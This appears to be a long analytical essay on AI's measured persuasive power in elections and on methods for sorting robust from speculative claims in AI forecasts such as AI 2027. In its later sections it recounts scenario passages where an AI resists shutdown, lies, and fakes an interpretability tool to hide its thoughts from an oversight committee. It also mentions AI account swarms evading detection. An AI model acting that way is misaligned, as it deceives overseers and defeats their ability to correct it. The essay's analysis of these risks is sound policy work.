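Fake accounts were more prominent in some places than this average suggests. In Georgia, they wrote one in four replies to posts by the candidates for governor. A journalist or campaign aide who read those replies to find out what voters thought would have got a distorted picture. Kokotajlo told Asterisk that he reads Reddit comments for this purpose himself, although he knows that bots could easily mislead him.

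### AI against expert persuaders

Experiments give a very different impression of what AI can do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations in all, in which AI systems competed against people at persuasion. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human who tried to increase that agreement, and then rated the stance again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

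The table gives the average shift compared with the control group, including results from two later experiments.

| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | The issues 7 days in advance | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
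| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 |

The points are positions on the scale, so the last row doesn't mean that 13% of people changed sides. But among participants who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

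The AI's lead seems to come mostly from writing more and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

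In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence relative to the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The conversations were also typed, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI would beat a canvasser on a doorstep.

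Most of the effect had faded by September 2026, when the researchers again surveyed 2,782 participants from the three experiments on attitudes, a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

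Applying these results to elections calls for further caution. Support for a party may be harder to move than support for the policy stances in the study, which the debaters chose because they thought they could argue them most persuasively. Everyone else, including the AI, argued the same stances. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI's effect on people's attitudes didn't predict its effect on their behaviour.

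### From ability to votes

A highly persuasive AI may not change the result of an election. For it to do so, someone has to deploy it, and voters have to come across it, pay attention, change their minds and vote differently.

Two illustrative cases use invented numbers for a state with 4 million voters. In the first, a campaign messages voters to invite them to chat with a very persuasive AI. In the second, a popular AI assistant has a slight political bias that affects its answers to ordinary questions about the election.

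| Link | Campaign chatbot | Slightly biased assistant | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to persuade | High | Low | Well measured for text conversations |
| Someone deploys it | Assumed | Assumed | Partly: visible ads, but few covert campaigns |
| It reaches voters | 10%, or 400,000 | 40%, or 1.6 million | Partly: surveys and some view counts |
| They pay attention | 2%, or 8,000 | All 1.6 million | Very little outside paid studies |
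| They change their minds | 20%, or 1,600 | 2%, or 32,000 | In experiments, mostly on policy questions |
| They change their votes | A quarter, or 400 | A quarter, or 8,000 | Not for these elections |

The assistant is only a tenth as good at changing minds, but it moves 20 times as many votes because so many more people use it and read its answers. If all 8,000 votes come from the other side, the margin changes by 16,000, or 0.4 percentage points. That could decide a very close race but not a landslide. The estimate of 400 votes also depends on the conversations taking place just before the election. If they took place ten months earlier, and the effect on votes faded at the same rate as the effect on attitudes did in the experiment, only about 60 votes would remain.

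*What 2026 looks like* also exaggerated how many Americans get their news from social media. The researcher Katja Grace pointed out that many older people rely on television, radio and print, and Kokotajlo added her correction to the text.

AI assistants now reach many voters. In a survey described by The Standard, one in five American voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and about two in five had already seen election information in an AI search summary, but only 1% considered AI their most credible source. The left-wing group Run for Something has launched a platform that tracks what language models write about candidates and recommends ways to influence it.

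There is no good evidence that any large AI company has biased its assistant to win votes. Kokotajlo told Asterisk that he doesn't think companies are doing this. If a careful company did, he would expect the bias to be too slight for outsiders to see, but he notes that no whistleblower has reported one and that companies have reasons to stay on good terms with both parties. A company would also need to measure whether its users' opinions were changing, which is technically difficult.

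If both campaigns in a race use equally persuasive AI systems, their effects may largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the companies supplying the AI could then hold the advantage, since they decide which positions their models can be used to argue for.

### Small effects or poor measurement?

Some people think AI has had little effect on elections, while others think researchers have been unable to detect its effect. The tiny audiences for the fake accounts that investigators found support the first view. The midterm results also matched many polls, which makes a large, sudden shift in the last days unlikely. But researchers couldn't tell from polls alone what caused a slower change in opinion, and a half-point shift is smaller than the polls' usual error.

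Ordinary surveys have the same problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d in vote share between two equal groups, with opinion divided about evenly, a researcher needs roughly 4/d² people in each. In the example, the biased assistant changes the votes of 0.5% of its users, so detecting the effect would take 4/0.005², or 160,000, people per group. With 1,000 per group, a survey could reliably detect only differences of about six percentage points or more. Surveying the same people before and after the election helps, but it would still take far more respondents than an ordinary poll.

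Public monitoring has also weakened. The Trump administration has scaled back efforts against foreign disinformation in American elections, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026). *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quoted sources before the midterms who described weakening cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry. Much of what outsiders know therefore comes from threat reports by technology firms and independent monitors. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) describes these reports as offering only "a glimpse" of how foreign adversaries are changing tactics.

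OpenAI and Anthropic now do some of this monitoring through centres they set up to watch for election misuse of their models, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026). The companies can see how people use their tools, but not what someone does with a model running on private computers.

Coordinated AI agents could make detection even harder. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2026), Schroeder and colleagues warn about large groups of AI-run accounts that keep stable identities, join online communities, adjust to people's reactions and create a false impression of agreement. Cyabra looks for signs such as simultaneous posts and the same talking points across different profiles, but a network of agents could vary both its timing and its talking points. If Cyabra's software failed to detect the network, it would count the posts as the work of real users, so the 99.8%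 figure can't rule out that such a network reached a large audience.

That is a good reason to distrust reassuring counts, but it isn't evidence that hidden networks exist or that they change votes. Even an undetected account has to attract readers and persuade them. The record so far makes a sudden AI-driven swing of several points in the midterms improbable. It is much weaker evidence about effects smaller than one point, or about opinions that AI influences slowly over several years.

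A field experiment could measure the effect of open campaigning by AI. A campaign would choose half of its precincts at random, offer voters there conversations with an AI, and compare the official results with those in the other half. Precinct results are public, so the experiment wouldn't have to rely on surveys. With enough precincts, a difference of one percentage point would show that AI's advantage persists outside studies that pay participants. A precise result close to zero would suggest that the obstacle is reaching voters or holding their attention.

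Studying covert networks requires data that only the platforms have. Independent researchers would need to know how often voters saw posts from AI-run accounts, including accounts that investigators identified months later, and to track those voters' opinions over time. If these posts were a tiny share of what voters saw, even counting the accounts found later, small effects would be the better explanation. If investigators kept finding networks with large audiences that earlier counts had missed, the counts from 2024 and 2026 would no longer be reassuring.

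Testing Kokotajlo's worry that assistants could gradually shape their users' views would take a longer study. Researchers could randomly assign tens of thousands of volunteers to different assistants for a year and compare how their political opinions change.

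## How to separate robust claims from speculative ones

Readers can check a scenario against events only after its dates have passed, which is too late for anyone who has to act on it. Scenario writers could help by marking the parts they believe most, but a story leaves little room for that. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example of how awkward it would sound: "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". Readers therefore have to sort the claims themselves. A robust claim stays true when the story's details and assumptions change within reason, while a speculative one needs most of them to be right. Eight steps help to tell them apart:

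1. Split the passage into separate claims.
2. Restate the main claim at several levels of specificity.
3. Note what each version depends on.
4. Find a base rate, or write down that there is none.
5. Estimate conditional probabilities as ranges.
6. Change the assumptions and see which versions still hold.
7. Check whether people who disagree about AI share the claim, and whether they reached it separately.
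8. Write resolution criteria and choose early indicators.

### Steps 1–3: split, restate, find the conditions

The Oversight Committee's vote in *AI 2027* is a good test because the passage ranges from a broad expectation about governments to an exact vote count. In the scenario, the White House worries about misalignment, OpenBrain's growing power and job losses, so it amends the company's existing contract to create the committee. When safety researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4, other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is close behind.

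The passage contains at least seven claims:

- The government gains a formal say in how the leading AI company runs.
- It gets this through a contract and not a law.
- Officials and company leaders make the decision together.
- The company has evidence, but no proof, that its best model is misaligned.
- A Chinese rival is two months behind.
- The committee votes on whether to stop using the model.
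- The vote is 6–4, in October 2027.

Once the claims are separate, a reader who finds the rivalry believable is less likely to accept the vote along with it.

The next step is to restate the main claim, starting with a version that commits to very little and adding one detail at a time:

1. By the end of 2028, the US government gains influence over frontier AI, meaning the most capable models.
2. It can stop a leading company from using or releasing a model.
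3. It shares that decision with the company's leaders in a joint committee.
4. The committee considers stopping a model that may be misaligned, and votes to carry on.
5. The vote is 6–4, in October 2027.

A reader can find out which events a claim depends on by deleting them from the story one at a time and checking whether the claim still follows. The leaked memo matters less than it seems to. The White House was already nervous because AI progress had repeatedly surprised it, so without the leak it might have acted a few months later. But without the evidence of misalignment, the committee would have had nothing to vote on.

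The joint committee also depends on the company's consent, since the government can't normally rewrite a contract alone. In the story, OpenBrain agrees, but a real company may go to court instead, as Anthropic did in response to the Pentagon in 2026.

### Steps 4–5: base rates and ranges

American officials must approve new aircraft, medicines and nuclear power plants, so government power over risky technologies has many precedents. These precedents alone don't give us a base rate, because a fair count would also include search engines and social networks, which developed without such approval.

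A few precedents come closer to a government power to stop an AI model. The federal government ran the railways from 1917 to 1920, and since 2025 it has held a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets the President veto some of the company's decisions. But the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952.

There is no base rate for a committee deciding whether to stop using a possibly misaligned AI. The introduction to *AI 2027* calls its own task impossible and compares it to predicting how a third world war would go. Reporting that no base rate exists is more honest than deriving one from a single famous disaster, such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In 1986, managers overruled engineers who had advised against launching Challenger in cold weather, and the shuttle broke apart. But NASA also postponed many launches for safety reasons, and hardly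 anyone remembers those.

A reader can then estimate the chance of each version, assuming that the version before it comes true. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose she gives new federal influence a 75–95% chance by the end of 2028 and, if that happens, gives the power to stop a model a 30–50% chance. Multiplying the low figures and then the high ones gives the overall range for the second version:

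0.75 × 0.30 ≈ 23% and 0.95 × 0.50 ≈ 48%

If officials gain that power, she gives the joint committee a 10–25% chance, because they could also use a regulator or a court order. If there is a committee, she puts the chance that it votes to continue with a suspect model at 10–30%. The exact month and split of the vote are easier to estimate. If the vote is equally likely to fall in any of the 24 months of 2027 and 2028, and a 6–4 split has about a one-in-four chance, the probability of a 6–4 vote in a given month is 1/24 × 1/4, or about 1%, so she writes 0.5–2%.

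Multiplying the ranges for each step gives about 0.2% to 4% for the fourth version, so "a few per cent at most" is as much as she can say. A figure of 1.3% would be too precise, because the second digit would come from the multiplication and not from anything she knows about committees. The range probably overstates her uncertainty, since the true figure reaches either end only if all her guesses are wrong in the same direction. As Soares's criticism of Carlsmith suggests, she should also estimate the fourth version's probability directly. If her answer is 15%, she has either set some steps too low or forgotten a route.

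### Step 6: change the assumptions

The AI Futures Project wrote a variant of its own story in which several companies are closely matched and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Those two changes were enough to make the rest of the story unfold very differently. A reader can also change a story's assumptions on a smaller scale, without writing a new scenario.

If AI develops at half the predicted speed, a vote in October 2027 becomes very unlikely, but the power to stop a model might still arrive later. A milestone, such as "within two years of AI doing most AI research", is therefore a more useful deadline than a calendar date. If the claim is still plausible with the new deadline, the speed of progress affects only its date.

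If several companies are within a month of the lead, a committee inside one of them can't slow the field, so officials would have more reason to create a body that covers every developer. Such a body is compatible with the power to stop a model, but mostly not with the joint committee. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the President merges the projects of five trailing American companies into OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. According to a footnote, this works because the companies' leaders cooperate and don't sue. With several leading companies, the committee therefore depends on a step like this merger, which is itself doubtful.

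A president who opposed federal control of companies could refuse to take the power to stop a model, or decline to use it. Some influence over AI seems to depend less on who holds office, since both the Biden and Trump administrations obtained voluntary promises from AI companies, but a promise gives officials much less power than a veto. A new president takes office in January 2029, so a reader who assumes slower progress may have to assume a different president too.

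The direction of the committee's vote is not a robust claim, even under the scenario's own assumptions. In *AI 2027*, the same committee hears the same evidence about the same rival, but votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. The result is a poor basis for a plan because two members changing sides would reverse it.

### Step 7: who agrees, and did they copy?

Agreement between scenarios is stronger evidence when their writers worked separately. Suppose a team is three times as likely to include a true claim as a false one. Finding a claim in one scenario then triples the odds that it is true, and finding it in two independent scenarios multiplies them by nine. If the second team copied the claim from the first, the two scenarios together only triple the odds.

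The Centre for Future Generations also expects governments to become closely involved with AI in some futures. Its definition of a US–China race includes nationalised companies, partnerships between states and companies, and investments of more than $10 billion. But its view isn't independent of *AI 2027*. Its staff consulted two *AI 2027* authors, took early ideas about what to track from Kokotajlo's 2021 story, and met regularly with other scenario writers to criticise each other's work. *Plan A* adds almost no independent support, because the AI Futures Project, which wrote it, also wrote *AI 2027*.

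The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) came out more than a year before *AI 2027*, so its claims can't have come from that forecast. One of its five scenarios is called "AI Disappoints", which makes the set a good place to look for claims that don't depend on rapid progress.

Critics of fast timelines are even more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulators to slow the use of AI where mistakes are dangerous, so they would probably accept that governments will have some power over it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to gain influence over lawmakers, which is a reason to doubt that officials would stop a model even if they had the power to. Neither account depends on anything like the committee. Forecasters with different views therefore share the claim that governments gain influence, but not the claim that they can restrain a leading company.

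Like-minded people can mistake their agreement for confirmation, especially after months of discussion. One remedy is to include people who disagree with them. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes how Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the risk AI poses to humanity. A claim that both sides of such a group accept has better support than one that five co-authors agree on.

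### Step 8: criteria and early indicators

The last step is to decide what would count as each version coming true, and which earlier events would change the estimate. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a method for finding such events. It uses a diagram that starts from the outcome someone cares about and adds events that would make it more or less likely. In the paper's example, someone starts with a 10% chance of being infected with a disease. Learning that she is vaccinated might halve it to 5%, and learning that she has also been exposed might then multiply it by 3.5, to 17.5%.

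The team interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. It asked which events, each with at least a 10% chance, would most change their estimate that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Staff turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely some of the events were and how much each would change their minds.

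This gives a question's value of information, which is how much its answer would change a forecast on average. Suppose a reader gives a 35% chance that officials gain the power to stop a model by the end of 2028. She is considering two indicators, again with invented numbers:

| Indicator by mid-2027 | Chance | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
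| The government publishes binding rules for testing frontier models | 30% | 70% | 20% | 21 points |
| An AI accident kills 1,000 people | 1% | 90% | 34.4% | About 1 point |

The accident would change her mind more if it happened, but it almost certainly won't, so she will learn little by watching for it. The testing rules are a much better indicator because she will learn something from either outcome.

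McCaslin and colleagues found that their questions due to resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The comparison somewhat favored their questions, because people on those platforms usually choose questions that interest them, not ones that serve as clues to human extinction. The result also relies on eight people's estimates of how much they would change their minds, often made after less than a minute's thought, and nobody can check those estimates until the questions resolve. The method is a good way to choose what to watch, but there is no evidence yet that it makes forecasts more accurate.

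Its resolution criteria are useful models for institutional claims. One question concerns AI taking administrative power over citizens. It resolves as true if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several things, such as keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The question writers also looked for cases in which a criterion would give the wrong answer. Applied to the Oversight Committee, the results might look like this:

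| Version | Resolution criterion, by 31 December 2028 | Case to guard against | Early indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence over frontier AI | A law, order or contract gives a federal body a new power over developers of leading models | A promise that companies can ignore | The government publishes its testing rules |
| Power to stop a model | A federal body can legally block or delay a leading company's use or release of a model | A company obeys an informal request | A company delays a release after a federal test |
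| Joint committee | An official document names a standing body of officials and company leaders that makes this decision | A forum that only gives advice | A contract gives officials seats inside a company |
| Vote to carry on | Minutes, testimony or two major news organisations report the vote | The vote stays secret | A company's own researchers formally ask it to stop using a model |

Because a vote could stay secret, the scorer should record a lack of evidence as "unresolved" rather than "false". She also has to define "leading company" in advance, for example as a company with a model in the top five on a named index.

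Several indicators appeared in the summer of 2026. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led, industry-funded body to test frontier models before deployment. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the administration was considering several proposals. In August the largest companies met officials to clear up confusion about rules that the government was keeping private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

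These events support the broad claim about influence. They are little evidence for the joint committee, because Hassabis's proposed body would test models from many companies without helping to manage any of those companies. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (Hajdari, 2026) is relevant to the committee's reason for carrying on, because it found that China had spent the year closing the gap and showed no sign of wanting to slow down.

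### The sorted claims

All the probabilities in this table are illustrative, and another reader could reasonably choose different ones.

| Version | Past cases | Chance if the row above is true | Overall chance | When the assumptions change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government gains influence over frontier AI by the end of 2028 | Many, for other risky technologies | – | 75–95% | Holds in all three cases | Robust |
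| It can stop a leading company's model | A few | 30–50% | 23–48% | Depends on the president, and may come later | Uncertain |
| It decides through a joint committee | Only partial parallels | 10–25% | 2–12% | Needs one clear leader and a willing company | Speculative |
| The committee votes to carry on with a suspect model | None | 10–30% | 0.2–4% | Two members could reverse it | Speculative |
| The vote is 6–4, in October 2027 | None | 0.5–2% | Less than 0.1% | Fails if anything shifts by a month | Story detail |

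The second version is more useful for planning than the first, even though it may well prove false, because it raises practical questions such as who would run the tests and how a company could appeal.

### Testing a policy in one detailed future

After sorting robust claims from speculative ones, an official still has to decide what to do. The AI Futures Project recommends "scenario scrutiny", which means writing a plausible story in which a proposed policy makes the world better. If nobody can write one, the proposal is probably flawed. Unlike scenario planning, this method tests a single plan.

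The project found such a gap while writing *Plan A*, in which it wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before AI could outperform the best human programmers. The two countries would need technology to check each other's compliance, and much of it didn't exist. The project therefore added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology.

Suppose Congress wants to create a joint committee with the power to stop a dangerous model. The two endings of *AI 2027* already provide much of what is needed to test this proposal. In the race ending, Agent-5 works out which evidence would make the committee stop it, and makes sure that evidence never appears. It even builds a fake tool for reading AI systems' thoughts, which is accurate in every test but reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers,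 who help catch Agent-4 lying. A committee that gets all its information from the company and its AI could vote conscientiously and still be wrong, so the proposal needs independent experts with access to the models.

OpenBrain also loses its lead over DeepCent because of the slowdown. Congress would have to decide in advance whether the government would then negotiate, accept a smaller lead or restart the work. The phrase "democratic oversight of AI" is appealing partly because it leaves such questions unanswered.

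The AI Futures Project compares a successful scenario to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand but which isn't enough to win the contract. It also warns that writers can become overconfident after working out a story in detail, or too attached to one future. The method involves checking whether every actor in the story is following its own interests. One reader objected in a comment that governments often don't, citing American tariffs. A policy that works only if every leader acts rationally should also be tested in a scenario where one leader acts irrationally.

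### Comparing policies across several futures

A policy's regret in a given future is the difference between its result and the best result any available policy would have achieved there. An official can calculate this regret without knowing which future will happen. The table compares three policies using invented costs in billions of dollars, with regret in brackets.

| Policy | Slow progress | Fast progress, no serious failure | A leading company uses a misaligned model | Largest regret |
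|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 10 (6) | 200 (160) | 160 |
| Small inspection office that can expand | 2 (2) | 4 (0) | 60 (20) | 20 |
| Joint committee with full control now | 30 (30) | 15 (11) | 40 (0) | 30 |

In the last future, for example, the joint committee is the best choice and costs $40 billion. Waiting costs $200 billion, so its regret is $160 billion. The inspection office is the best policy in only one of the three futures, but it is never far from the best, and its largest regret is smaller than any other policy's.

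Three scenarios are easy to compare by hand, but their author may have left out the one that matters. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes how the American Press Association asked 74 commentators in 1893 to predict life in the 1990s. One foresaw that businesses would communicate electrically, and another thought three hours would be a long working day. Some commentators predicted well, but nobody in 1893 could have known which ones to trust.

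Their answer is robust decision making, a method for what they call deep uncertainty. This is a situation in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely different outcomes are, or how to value them. All three apply to superhuman AI and governments. Analysts begin by listing four things, shown here for the Oversight Committee:

- **Policies:** waiting, an inspection office or a joint committee
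- **Uncertainties:** the speed of AI progress, the number of leading companies, the rival's distance and the chance of detecting misalignment
- **Measures of success:** lives, money, and how much control citizens keep over their government
- **Relationships:** how a policy and the uncertain factors together produce a result

A computer then combines possible values of the uncertainties into hundreds or even millions of futures. Four uncertainties with ten possible values each give 10,000 futures, so testing three policies in every future takes 30,000 runs. The computer searches for futures in which a policy does badly. If it finds any, the analysts change the policy and search again. The case for a policy is stronger when the search finds no such futures.

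Lempert and colleagues tried this on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. No fixed policy was robust, so they looked for one that could adapt. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes a "safety valve" for climate policy, which keeps emissions falling but limits the cost. The inspection office works similarly if the law specifies in advance what would make it expand, such as a failed test at a leading company.

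For AI, the modeled relationships are the weakest part, because nobody has a tested model of how a president responds to a misaligned AI, and running a bad model many times doesn't make it more accurate. But a search can still help identify which assumptions a policy depends on. If the joint committee fails in almost every future in which companies are less than two months apart, officials know that they should first find out how far apart the companies are.

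### Why a speculative claim can justify preparation

Lempert and colleagues suggest asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change a decision. Suppose that only the first and last futures in the table are possible, and that the chance of a leading company using a misaligned model is d. The inspection office has a lower expected cost than waiting when:

2(1 − d) + 60d < 200d

This is true whenever d is above about 1.4%, and the joint committee becomes cheaper than the office only above about 58%. Two officials who put the danger at 3% and 50% could therefore both support the office, although they would disagree about almost everything in *AI 2027*.

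The committee's vote is speculative, but the broader danger that a company keeps using a misaligned model still deserves attention. That could happen without a joint committee, so it is more likely than the few per cent in the fourth row. Preparation should address the danger however it arises.

The size of the loss also matters. If the loss from waiting were 100 times as large in the worst future, and the office would still prevent 70% of the damage, the office would be worth its cost at a probability of about 1 in 7,000. A reader who ignores every event with less than a 1% chance would miss this. This arithmetic can be abused, because someone can always imagine a loss large enough to justify any expense, so it is reasonable to ask for some evidence that the danger is possible and that the preparation would reduce it.

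A precaution can also create a ruinous risk. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, some members of the Oversight Committee, which controls the AI, fantasise about taking over the world, so the committee lets all its members read each other's conversations with the AI. An official comparing policies should therefore add a fourth future to the table, in which the people in charge of a powerful AI abuse it. The joint committee might do much worse in that future than an office that can inspect models but not command them.
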